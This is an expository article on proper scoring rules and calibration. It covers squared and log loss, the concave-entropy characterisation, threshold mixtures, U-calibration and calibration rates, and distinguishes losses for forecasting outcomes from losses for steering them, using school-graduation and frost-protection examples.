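# Proper scoring rules and the choice of loss for forecasting versus steering outcomes

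## Losses that score forecasts and losses that score outcomes

In statistics and machine learning, a loss is a number that a person or a training algorithm tries to make small. Many losses measure how far a prediction was from what happened, while others measure how undesirable the outcome was, regardless of what anyone predicted. A proper scoring rule, also called a proper loss, is a loss on probability forecasts that has the lowest average when the forecaster gives the true probability of the event. Weather services grade forecasts with proper losses, and language models learn to predict text by minimising one. Proper losses reward good forecasts, but people often want a predictor because they hope to change what happens.

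Suppose a school district wants more of its pupils to graduate. A predictor gives each pupil a probability p of graduating, and staff use it to decide who gets extra help, as with the early warning systems that US states use. The outcome y is 1 if the pupil graduates and 0 if not. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, compare two losses for a case like this. One is squared error, (p − y)², which is small when the forecast is close to the outcome. The other is 1 − y, which does not include p and is 0 if the pupil graduates and 1 if not.

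Squared error and the loss 1 − y, where y is 1 if a student graduates and 0 otherwise, can rank the same two cases in opposite order. Suppose Ana and Ben are each given a 0.2 probability of graduating. Ana's school finds her a tutor and she graduates, so her squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and her loss 1 − y is 0. Ben gets no help and drops out, so his squared error is 0.04 and his loss 1 − y is 1. By squared error, the district did well with Ben and badly with Ana. Ana's forecast may have been right when the predictor made it, but it looks wrong afterwards because the school acted on it and the tutoring worked. Kim and Perdomo describe this as a tension between forecasting outcomes and steering them. A loss such as 1 − y is a steering loss because it depends on which outcome occurs, not on how well anyone predicted it.

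In a file of old school records, every y is already fixed, so the steering loss 1 − y has the same total for every predictor and training cannot reduce it. The loss differs between predictors only when their outputs change what the school does and those changes affect who graduates.

In most practical decisions, the loss depends on both the action and the outcome. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a loss of 1, and getting soaked without one has a loss of 4. If the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 4p, so carrying it is better when p is above 1/4. The action that minimises expected loss, taking the forecast as the true probability, is called the best response to the forecast. Computer scientists also call choosing it post-processing, because it happens after the prediction is made. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) model the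 user of a forecast as an agent who trusts the forecaster and chooses the best response. Someone with a better coat, for example, would apply a different loss to the same p.

### What makes a loss proper

Let q be the true probability that y = 1, and let ℓ(p, y) be the loss for forecasting p when the outcome is y. Before the outcome is known, the expected loss of saying p is

L(p, q) = q ℓ(p, 1) + (1 − q) ℓ(p, 0).

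The loss is proper if L(q, q) ≤ L(p, q) for every p and q, so no other forecast does better on average than the truth. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when p = q, so every other forecast does worse on average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the same definition for rewards, with the inequality reversed. If q is read as the forecaster's own belief, a strictly proper loss gives the forecaster a reason to report that belief honestly, but it doesn't ensure that the belief is a good one.

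Squared error passes the test. Put (p − y)² into the formula for expected loss and expand:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q.

Adding and subtracting q² turns the right-hand side into

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term contains p, and it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so squared error is strictly proper. Squared error on probability forecasts is usually called the Brier score.

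Absolute error, |p − y|, can reward exaggerated forecasts over honest ones, although the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists it next to squared error among the losses one might use for a 0/1 outcome. If the outcome is 1 with probability q, the expected loss is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + p(1 − 2q). This is linear in p, so a forecast of 0 or 1 minimizes it. With q = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is 0.42 for an honest forecast of 0.7 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1. A school that trained a rich enough model on absolute error would get only zeros and ones, and couldn't tell a pupil with a 55% chance of graduating from one with a 95% chance.

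The third loss in common use is log loss, which charges −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't. It too is strictly proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that it is the same thing as the cross-entropy loss on which developers train large language models. The expected losses for an event with a true probability of 0.7, using natural logarithms, are:

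| Forecast p | Squared error | Absolute error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Some other scores have the same flaw as absolute error, but less obviously. For example, one could score a forecast of a continuous quantity, such as temperature, by the probability density it gave to the value that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and show that it is improper, because forecasters can raise their expected score by overstating the density of the likeliest values. They find the same flaw in a probability score that three meteorologists proposed for weather forecasts in 1999.

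Properness matters for training as well as for honesty. Gneiting and Raftery explain that if a family of models contains the true distribution, and someone fits it to data by minimising the average of a strictly proper loss, the fitted parameters approach the true ones as the sample grows. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting statistical models, is the special case in which the loss is log loss.

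### Paying a weatherman for the truth

The theory began with Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, which observed that a forecaster graded by an arbitrary score might find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather, and would end up "hedging" or "playing the system". Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the squared score to avoid influencing forecasters in undesirable ways. The statistician I. J. Good suggested what is now called the logarithmic score, as a way to encourage accurate probability estimates, in a lecture of September 1951 later printed as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy gave a general description of the payment rules that lead forecasters to report their actual probabilities when an event has finitely many possible outcomes. In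 a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that he had started from the problem of how to pay a weatherman to do this. He added that someone named Gleason had found an error in the paper, affecting the case of just two possible weathers, which McCarthy "never understood exactly". According to Gneiting and Raftery, the word "proper" apparently comes from Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968. In 1971 Leonard Savage made the rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, and Hendrickson and Buehler extended McCarthy's result to continuous quantities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces this work up to Gneiting and Raftery, whose version covers general probability spaces.

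### The forecast's error and the event's unpredictability

The expansion of squared error deserves a second look:

expected squared error = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecast's error. The second is the unpredictability of the event, which remains even if the forecaster knows q exactly. It is largest, at 0.25, when q is 0.5, and it is zero when q is 0 or 1.

Brier's paper illustrates both terms with ten forecasts of rain, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. His formula adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. The scores here are halved to match the scale used above. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21, which is 0.3 × 0.7. Forecasting 0.2 every time would have scored 0.22. The extra 0.01 is (0.2 − 0.3)², the penalty for getting the overall rate wrong.

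The actual forecaster scored 0.095, well below the apparent floor of 0.21. This was possible because 0.3 was only the average. The forecaster could partly tell which of the ten occasions looked wet and which looked dry, so the relevant q varied between them. Similarly, suppose that 70% of pupils with a certain attendance record graduate, and that their grades split them into equal halves with graduation rates of 90% and 50%. The unpredictability is 0.21 given attendance alone, but adding grades lowers it to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) make explicit that uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the information at hand, and that richer data can reduce it. So "the true probability" that a pupil will graduate generally means the probability given the information available to the predictor.

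An average score therefore reflects both a forecaster's skill and their luck in being assigned predictable cases. In a district where 95% of pupils graduate, someone who says 0.95 for everybody gets an expected squared error of 0.0475. In a district where half graduate, a forecaster could learn a great deal about each pupil and still do worse. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations. Atmospheric scientists try to correct for differences in difficulty with skill scores, which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the greatest improvement possible. Skill scores are usually improper even when the underlying score is proper, although Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier score the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

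Properness concerns only the first term. The definition compares the expected losses of different forecasts p for a fixed q, so the second term is constant and doesn't affect which forecast has the lowest expected loss. If the forecast could move q, the second term would no longer be constant, and a forecaster could lower the loss by making the event more predictable, in either direction.

### The curve behind every proper loss

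Squared error and log loss belong to an infinite family of losses, all of which can be built by a simple recipe. The recipe uses H(q) = L(q, q), the expected loss of a forecaster who knows the probability q and reports it. Statisticians call H the entropy of the loss. For squared error, H(q) = q(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0 and q = 1 and peaks at q = 1/2.

The theorem, which goes back to McCarthy and Savage and which Gneiting and Raftery put on a rigorous footing, is that a loss on 0/1 outcomes is proper exactly when it has the form

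ℓ(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p) H′(p)

ℓ(p, 0) = H(p) − p H′(p)

for some concave function H, meaning one that never bends upwards. Here H′ is the slope of H. At a corner, where the slope jumps, any value between the slopes on the two sides will do. (A technical condition limits where the loss may be infinite.) The loss is strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave, with no straight stretches. For rewards everything changes sign and the curve is convex, which is why the literature speaks of a characterisation by convex functions. Kleinberg and colleagues give the version for losses.

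The reason it works is geometric. Substituting the two formulas into the expected loss gives

L(p, q) = H(p) + H′(p)(q − p).

L(p, q) is the height at q of the tangent line to H at p. A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so L(p, q) is at least H(q), the expected loss of an honest forecast. Conversely, if the loss is proper, H must be concave. For any fixed forecast p, the expected loss is a straight line as q varies. Properness means that H(q) is the minimum of these lines at q, and the minimum of a set of straight lines is always concave.

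Squared error comes from H(p) = p(1 − p), whose slope is 1 − 2p. The first formula gives p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − 2p) = (1 − p)², the squared error when y = 1. The second gives p(1 − p) − p(1 − 2p) = p², the squared error when y = 0.

Log loss comes from Shannon's entropy, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), the measure of uncertainty used in information theory. The slope of H is log(1 − p) − log p. In the first formula, the terms in log(1 − p) cancel, leaving −p log p − (1 − p) log p = −log p. The second formula gives −log(1 − p) in the same way.

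The vertical gap between the tangent and the curve, L(p, q) − H(q), is the regret of forecasting p, which is the extra expected loss compared with forecasting q itself. For squared error the gap is (p − q)². For log loss it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that the expected value of any proper loss, not just squared error, splits into regret, which measures the forecast's error, and entropy, which measures the outcome's unpredictability.

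All strictly proper losses have the same ideal forecast, but they penalize deviations from it differently. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.01 and it happens, the squared error is about 0.98 and the log loss is about 4.6. If the forecast were 0.0001 instead, the squared error would barely change, but the log loss would double to about 9.2. The choice among proper losses therefore affects where a predictor makes its errors when it can't match q for every pupil.

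A loss whose curve has straight stretches is proper but not strictly proper. One example is the loss that equals 0 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens, 1 if it doesn't, and ½ if the forecast is exactly ½. Its curve is the smaller of q and 1 − q, which forms two straight lines that meet at q = ½. An honest forecast minimizes the expected loss, but so do many dishonest ones. For an event with q = 0.7, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same expected loss as a forecast of 0.7.

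The steering loss 1 − y is an extreme case. Its expected value is 1 − q whatever the forecast, so its curve is a straight line. It technically meets the definition of proper, because all forecasts tie and so none beats the truth. Gneiting and Raftery also note that adding a function of the outcome alone to a strictly proper score leaves it strictly proper. So (p − y)² + (1 − y) is a strictly proper loss, and on a file of old school records it would train exactly the same predictor as squared error. But designers using the two losses to run a live system that can influence pupils would have quite different goals. The definition of properness holds q fixed, so it doesn't separate the two losses.

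### Calibration

A single forecast of 0.7 is hard to check, because the pupil either graduates or doesn't. A large number of such forecasts is easier. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases given forecast p, the event happens in a fraction p of them. When a calibrated forecaster says there is a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. For an invented class of 300 pupils, the check might look like this:

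| Forecast | Pupils given it | Graduated | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 150 | 135 | 0.90 |

The top and bottom rows are calibrated, but the forecasts in the middle row are too low. Kleinberg and colleagues measure calibration error by taking, for each forecast value, the gap between the number of events the forecasts implied and the number that occurred, then adding up the gaps. The middle row implied 60 graduates and there were 70, so the calibration error is 10. Changing the 0.6s to 0.7s would remove it. Brier did a similar check on 85 rain forecasts, found that the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies were related, and concluded that the forecaster ought to adjust the scale.

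Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy about each case. Someone who gave all 300 pupils the overall graduation rate, 220 out of 300 or about 0.73, would be perfectly calibrated but would tell the school nothing about whom to help. This constant forecast has a higher average squared error, about 0.196, than the predictor in the table, which averages about 0.153 even with its flawed middle row.

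Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a starker example. Half the cases have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, and a predictor says 0.5 for all of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but its expected squared error is 0.25. Of that, 0.09 would remain even if every forecast matched the true probability. The other 0.16 comes from giving both halves the same forecast. Relabelling the forecasts can't remove it, because every case would still get the same label. Removing it requires a predictor that keeps more of the available information.

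### When the loss is unknown or the forecast changes the outcome

Picking a loss and training a predictor on it, as is usually done, relies on two assumptions. The first is that whoever trains the predictor knows which loss its forecasts will be used to minimize. This wouldn't matter if forecasts were perfect, because anyone could use the true q to choose the best action under their own loss. But real predictors are imperfect, and a school board may set or change its priorities long after the predictor is built. The second assumption is that the forecast does not affect the outcome. This is reasonable for rain, but it is false when a pupil's forecast decides whether they get a tutor, because the tutor is meant to change the outcome.

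Several approaches mainly address the first assumption. The oldest is to train on a strictly proper loss and let each user best-respond to the forecasts. An alternative is to wait until the decision's loss is known and train on that loss directly. A third is to train an omnipredictor, a single predictor that works for every loss in a family: best-responding to its forecasts does nearly as well as the best decision rule in a benchmark class.

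When forecasts change outcomes, one can look for the performatively optimal predictor, which has the lowest loss when each candidate is scored on the data its own use would produce. One can also settle for a fixed point, a forecast that equals the probability of the outcome once the forecast has been made. Kim and Perdomo propose learning how each decision a school could make would change each pupil's chances, so that the school can choose its goal afterwards. When a forecaster's advice determines what a client does, the client can give the forecaster a stake in the result, as in McCarthy's example of selling the business to the weatherman.

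## The case for forecasting with a proper loss and deciding afterwards

Suppose a fruit grower can pay 20 to protect an orchard from frost tonight, and would lose 100 if frost struck the unprotected trees. If the probability of frost is q, leaving the trees unprotected costs 100q on average, so the grower should protect them when q is above 0.2. A neighbour with hardier trees, who pays the same for protection but would lose only 40, should protect them when q is above 0.5. Both growers can use the same forecast of q, and the forecaster doesn't need to know anything about their trees.

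The main argument for training a predictor on a proper loss and leaving the decisions to its users is that the same forecast can serve users with different losses. Anyone who knows the probability of an outcome can work out the best action for any loss, including one that nobody has thought of yet. A frost warning set to go off at a probability of 0.2 would be less useful. It would suit a grower who should act at 0.2, but a neighbour who should act only above 0.5 couldn't tell whether the risk had passed that level.

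The argument assumes that the action doesn't change q, the chance of the outcome. For example, covering trees prevents frost damage but doesn't make frost less likely. When an action does change the chance of the outcome, as tutoring does, the user needs a separate probability for each action.

### Every decision problem gives a proper loss

Let ℓ(a, y) be a user's loss from taking action a when the outcome is y, and let a(p) be the action that minimizes the user's expected loss under the forecast p. If the forecaster's score is the user's loss, ℓ(a(p), y), then the score is a proper loss, meaning that no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability. When the true probability is q, forecasting q leads the user to take a(q), which has the lowest expected loss of any action. Any other forecast p leads the user to take a(p), which can at best tie with a(q).

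Kleinberg and colleagues prove this for 0/1 outcomes. *Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) credits a more general proof to Grünwald and Dawid (2004).

The curve H(q), the expected loss of an honest forecaster, shows the same thing. In the orchard, protecting gives an expected loss of 20 whatever q is, and not protecting gives 100q. H is the lower of these two lines, which meet at q = 0.2, so this loss is proper but not strictly proper. Each further action would add another line, and H would still be concave. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove the converse, that any concave curve with finitely many straight pieces comes from a decision problem with one action for each piece.

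### Every proper loss is a mixture of yes/no decisions

Squared error has a smooth curve, so it doesn't match the loss from any single decision with a few actions. But in 1989 Mark Schervish showed that, under mild technical conditions, every proper loss for a 0/1 event is a weighted mixture of the losses from yes/no decisions like the grower's, with different thresholds.

To see how, put all such decisions on one scale. Divide the costs by the damage from an unprotected event, so that the damage is 1 and protection costs c. The user then protects when the forecast is above c. Next, subtract c whenever the event happens, since even someone with perfect foresight would have paid that much. This leaves only the cost of mistakes, which is 1 − c for a missed event and c for a false alarm. If w(c) is the weight on the decision with threshold c, the mixture is

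ℓ(p, 1) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, for c from p to 1

ℓ(p, 0) = ∫ c w(c) dc, for c from 0 to p.

If the event happens, users with thresholds above p suffer because they didn't protect themselves. If it doesn't happen, users with thresholds below p have paid for protection they didn't need. A proper loss can also include a term that depends only on the outcome.

For squared error, w(c) = 2 at every threshold, so the integrals are (1 − p)² and p², the squared errors for the two outcomes. For log loss, w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). The factor 1 − c cancels in the first integral, leaving the integral of 1/c from p to 1, which is −log p. The second integral similarly gives −log(1 − p). Gneiting and Raftery report this contrast between the even weights of squared error and the uneven weights of log loss. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) relates the weights to the curvature of H, which gives a short way to find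 them. For squared error, H is c − c², whose second derivative is −2, and the weight is the negative of that, 2.

| Threshold c | Weight in squared error | Weight in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 11.1 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 101 |

Squared error is twice the average loss from mistakes across users whose thresholds for acting are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Log loss gives far more weight to users who act on very small or very large probabilities, such as someone buying cheap protection against a disaster. A loss is strictly proper if it gives some weight to every interval of thresholds, because any dishonest forecast then misleads some users whose thresholds have weight.

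Scoring forecasts only by the share of correct yes/no calls puts all the weight on the 0.5 threshold, which can hide large differences between forecasts. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) combine reports of 0.3 and 0.8 using several standard formulas. The results range from 0.55 to 0.86, yet four of the formulas lead to the same decision at a threshold of 0.5.

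Different proper losses often rank the same forecasters differently, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes, and the weights can guide the choice among them. Someone who knows roughly which thresholds the users have can weight those thresholds most. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does this for medical risk models, where missing a disease and treating a healthy patient rarely do equal harm. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) applies the same idea to clinical evaluation. It also recounts David Hand's finding about AUC, a popular measure of how well a classifier ranks cases. For a calibrated classifier, AUC is also an average of losses over different decisions, but with weights that few users would choose.

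### A more accurate forecaster can give worse advice

When forecasts are imperfect, a lower proper loss doesn't guarantee better decisions for a particular user. Suppose that on half of all nights the probability of frost is 0.1, and on the other half it is 0.3. Two forecasters advise the first grower, who protects above 0.2:

| | Truth | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast on safer nights | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
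| Forecast on riskier nights | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Expected squared error | 0.150 | 0.158 | 0.156 |
| Grower's average cost | 15 | 15 | 20 |

B has the lower squared error, but its forecasts cost the grower more. With A's forecasts, the grower leaves the trees unprotected on the safer nights, at an average cost of 10, and pays 20 for protection on the riskier ones. Someone who knew the true probabilities would do the same. With B's forecasts, the grower never protects the trees, and the riskier nights cost 30 on average. B also has the lower log loss, so switching to that loss doesn't help.

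The threshold mixture explains the reversal. A forecast p leads a yes/no user to the wrong action only if the user's threshold c lies between p and the true q, and the expected loss from the mistake is then |q − c|. For thresholds between 0.10 and 0.19, A's forecasts are worse than B's, because A's 0.19 leads these users to protect on safer nights. For thresholds between 0.19 and 0.21, B's are worse. Outside these ranges the two do equally well. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, so B's advantage over the wide range outweighs A's over the narrow one, even though A is better for the grower, whose threshold is in the narrow range.

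A low enough forecast error limits the average regret of every yes/no user. When c lies between p and q, |q − c| is never more than |p − q|. A user's average regret is therefore at most the average gap between forecast and truth, which is at most the square root of the average of (p − q)². For B this bound is 0.078, or 7.8 in the grower's units, and the actual regret is 5. But nobody can observe (p − q)² directly. B's score of 0.156 comes mostly from the unpredictability of frost, and we can't tell from the score alone how much of it comes from B's error.

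Following a forecaster can even be worse than always using the event's overall frequency. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, an event happens in half of all rounds, and a forecaster who says only 0 or 1 is right 80% of the time, whether or not the event happens. The forecaster's average squared error is 0.20, lower than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5. Suppose a user has a threshold of 0.1, with a loss of 0.9 for a miss and 0.1 for a false alarm (half the stakes in the original). Following the forecaster, this user has a miss in 10% of rounds and a false alarm in another 10%, for an average loss of 0.1. With a constant forecast of 0.5, the user would always protect and have only false alarms, in half the rounds, for an average loss of 0.05.

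In this example, anyone with a threshold below 0.2 or above 0.8 would do better to ignore the forecaster. Changing the proper loss can't rule out such cases. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for every bounded proper loss, some forecasts do as well as always forecasting the overall frequency but do much worse than that on some other proper loss.

### How calibration protects users

Forecasters A and B both separate the two kinds of night perfectly, but their probabilities are wrong. A grower who kept records would notice that frost came on 30% of the nights when B forecast 0.19, and would start protecting the crop on those nights. If B were calibrated, the grower would not need to make this correction.

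Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in the 1990s that when forecasts are calibrated, every user's best response to a forecast of p is also the best single action for the cases given that forecast. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) describe two benefits. "No surprises" means that the average loss is what the user expected from the forecasts, and "no regrets" means that no other way of turning the forecasts into actions would have lowered it. Conversely, if forecasts are miscalibrated, some user could gain by reinterpreting them.

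Forecasts that are only approximately calibrated still limit a user's regret. For losses between −1 and 1, Kleinberg and colleagues show that a user's total regret, compared with responding to the overall frequency, is at most four times the calibration error. The proof groups the rounds by forecast. In a group with forecast p, where the event happened in a fraction f of rounds, responding to p instead of f adds at most an average of 4|p − f| to the user's loss per round. Responding to f would have been at least as good for that group as responding to the overall frequency, so adding up the groups gives the bound.

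### U-calibration

Calibration is sufficient for this protection but not necessary. Suppose an event happens in half of all rounds and a forecaster says 0.5 every time, which is perfectly calibrated. If each forecast then moves a tiny, different amount towards the actual outcome, every forecast improves and no user loses by it. But each forecast value now occurs only once, so the observed frequency for that value is either 0 or 1, and the calibration error rises from zero to about half the number of rounds.

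Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition. Let β be the fraction of rounds in which the event happened. The U-calibration error of forecasts p₁, …, p_T is

UCal = max over ℓ of [ Σ ℓ(pₜ, yₜ) − Σ ℓ(β, yₜ) ],

where ℓ ranges over all proper losses with values between −1 and 1. Since every decision problem gives a proper loss, this is the largest regret of any user with bounded losses, compared with hearing β every time. If it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, every such user's average regret shrinks towards zero or below.

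Checking the yes/no decisions is nearly enough to cover the infinitely many proper losses. A V-shaped loss has the curve −|p − v|, with a corner at v. It equals twice the loss from the yes/no decision with threshold v, plus a term that depends only on the outcome. Apart from such terms, every bounded proper loss is a mixture of V-shaped losses with a total weight of at most 2. The largest regret on any V-shaped loss is therefore between half the U-calibration error and the full error.

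This also makes U-calibrated forecasts easy to produce. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm draws each forecast at random around the past frequency of the event, with a spread that narrows as the record grows. The spread is chosen so that a user with any threshold v protects with the same probability as if they were running Hedge on their own losses. Hedge is a standard learning algorithm that favours actions with a good record. The expected U-calibration error over T rounds is at most a constant times √T, so the average per round falls at least as fast as 1/√T. No algorithm can improve on this rate in general, even if it knows the user's loss in advance. The forecasts must be random because an adversary who could predict them could make the event happen exactly when the forecast was below 0.5.

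The benchmark in U-calibration is easy to meet, though. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who forecasts 1/4 on half of all days, when the event never happens, and 3/4 on the other half, when it always does. No user does worse with these forecasts than with a constant forecast of 1/2, so the U-calibration error is zero. But a user with a threshold of 0.1 buys protection every day, even though the record would show that the event never happens when the forecast is 1/4.

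Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever forecasts are miscalibrated, some user has swap regret, meaning the user would have done better by consistently replacing certain actions with others. They think this matters most when a strategic opponent controls the outcomes, and doubt it matters much for weather. Hu and Wu's example suggests it can matter there too, at least for users who don't keep records.

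With three or more possible outcomes, it isn't enough to check each outcome separately. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example with nine equally long periods, in which the forecasts for outcomes 1, 2 and 3 are:

| What happens | Forecast in two periods | Forecast in one period |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | ⅔, 0, ⅓ | ⅓, 0, ⅔ |
| Outcome 2 | ⅓, ⅔, 0 | ⅔, ⅓, 0 |
| Outcome 3 | 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 0, ⅔, ⅓ |

Each outcome's probability is perfectly calibrated on its own. Outcome 1, for example, gets a forecast of ⅔ in three periods and happens in two of them. But suppose a user has two actions. The first action's payoffs, converted to losses, are 3, 0 and 1 under the three outcomes, and the second's are 1, 3 and 6. When the forecast is (⅔, ⅓, 0), the user picks the second action because its expected loss is 5/3, against 2 for the first. Outcome 2 then happens, and the user loses 3 instead of 0. In all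 other periods the user picks the first action, as they would if the forecast were always ⅓ for each outcome. The regret is therefore 3 in a ninth of all periods, so the average regret stays at ⅓ per period however long the forecasting continues.

The V-shaped losses have no simple counterpart here either. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that with four or more outcomes, no family of losses that varies reasonably smoothly with finitely many parameters can generate all the bounded proper losses as mixtures. They still give an algorithm whose expected regret on each loss is at most a constant times K√T for K outcomes. This guarantee is slightly weaker because it covers any loss fixed in advance, but not the worst one in hindsight.

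### How quickly forecasts can become calibrated

Full calibration is harder to achieve than U-calibration. Researchers study it as a game of T rounds. In each round, an adversary chooses the outcome without seeing that round's forecast, aiming to make the total calibration error large. In 1998 Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomizes can keep the expected error to about T^(2/3) without knowing how the outcomes arise. No one improved that bound for more than two decades. In 2021 Qiao and Valiant proved that an adversary can force an error of at least about T^0.528, so no forecaster can guarantee an error as low as √T.

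*Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) improved both bounds by analysing a game played with plus and minus signs on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell. The other puts a sign there and may erase minuses to its left and pluses to its right. Roughly, the signs track forecasts that have run too low or too high, and the number of signs left at the end determines how much calibration error an adversary can force. The paper raised the lower bound to T^0.54389 and showed that some exponent below 2/3 is achievable, without giving its value. Its proof didn't give a practical algorithm, but *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) supplies an efficient one. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gave the first explicit exponent, about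 0.66294.

The best exponent is therefore somewhere between 0.544 and 0.663. Ignoring constant factors, the average error after a million forecasts would be between 0.0018 and 0.0095, compared with 0.001 at the √T rate.

### Measuring calibration by what it costs users

Hu and Wu showed how to keep the full protection of calibration at nearly the faster rate. Their calibration decision loss is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event when that forecast was made. It is zero only for perfectly calibrated forecasts, so it is positive for a forecaster who says 1/4 when there is no risk.

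Ordinary calibration error often overstates how much miscalibration harms decisions. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 0.4 and on 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.6. The average calibration error is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is at least 0.5 loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts wouldn't change what they do. Other users would lose something, but every error rarely hurts the same user. Hu and Wu prove that the decision loss is at most twice the average calibration error and can be as small as the square of that error. Their algorithm reduces the average decision loss at a rate of log T/√T, which is faster than any algorithm can reduce calibration error.

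Smooth calibration, another relaxation, treats nearly equal forecasts as if they were the same. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) shows that the best possible rate is √T, which an algorithm from 2024 already achieves. But smooth calibration isn't enough to protect users. Suppose a forecaster says 0.499 whenever the event is going to happen and 0.501 whenever it isn't. The smooth calibration error is tiny, but a user with a threshold of 0.5 is wrong every time. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to the forecasts before acting restores a guarantee. In this example, the noise would make the user right about half the time, as with a calibrated forecast of 0.5.

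The best known rates for the total error over T rounds, ignoring constants, are:

| What is measured | Best guarantee for the forecaster | What an adversary can force |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | T^0.663 | T^0.544 |
| Calibration decision loss | √T log T | √T |
| Smooth calibration error | √T | √T |
| U-calibration error | √T | √T |

Decision loss has a serious weakness for a user who needs to check forecasts from someone else. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread continuously between 1/3 and 2/3. Every forecast value appears only once in any sample, so with hindsight one could replace each forecast with the outcome that followed it. The measured decision loss is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample. They conclude that no measure can both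 bound the regret of everyone who best-responds to the exact forecast and approach zero as the sample from a calibrated forecaster grows.

One of the two main ways around this is to limit the corrections that count. Gopalan and colleagues (2025) show that decision loss becomes measurable if only monotone corrections count, meaning those that never reverse the order of two forecasts. They also show that isotonic regression, a common method that fits the best monotone correction to past data, does nearly as well for every bounded proper loss as the best monotone correction for that loss. So the user of an existing predictor can recalibrate it once, without first choosing a loss. Bairaktari and colleagues object that limiting the corrections is arbitrary and weakens the guarantee. For example, a monotone correction can't repair a forecaster if the events they give a 0.6 chance happen less often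 than those they give a 0.4 chance.

They prefer to change how the user acts. If users round forecasts to, say, the nearest tenth before responding, each value comes up often enough to check. Their measure bounds every user's swap regret under roughly this kind of response rule, and its sampling error shrinks at close to the best possible rate. Rounding does little harm, because few decisions depend on the difference between 0.31 and 0.32.

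### Choosing between calibrated forecasters

Calibration makes a forecaster safe to trust, but it doesn't identify the most useful one. Suppose an event happens on half of all days. Forecaster C says 0.3 on half of the days and 0.7 on the rest. Forecaster D says 0 on 10% of days, 1 on another 10% and 0.5 on the remaining 80%. Both are perfectly calibrated, and D has the lower squared error, 0.20 against 0.21. But a user who takes protection when the forecast is above 0.5 makes the wrong call on 40% of days with D and only 30% with C. A user with a threshold of 0.1 would do better with D, because D's zeros identify days when protection is unnecessary.

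Foster and Sergiu Hart introduced calibeating in 2023. A forecaster calibeats a rival if the forecaster's squared error is no higher than the rival's would be if each of the rival's forecasts were replaced with the observed frequency of the event on the occasions when the rival gave that forecast. The simplest method is to keep a running average of outcomes for each value the rival announces and forecast that average. This preserves the rival's ability to tell cases apart while correcting the rival's numbers.

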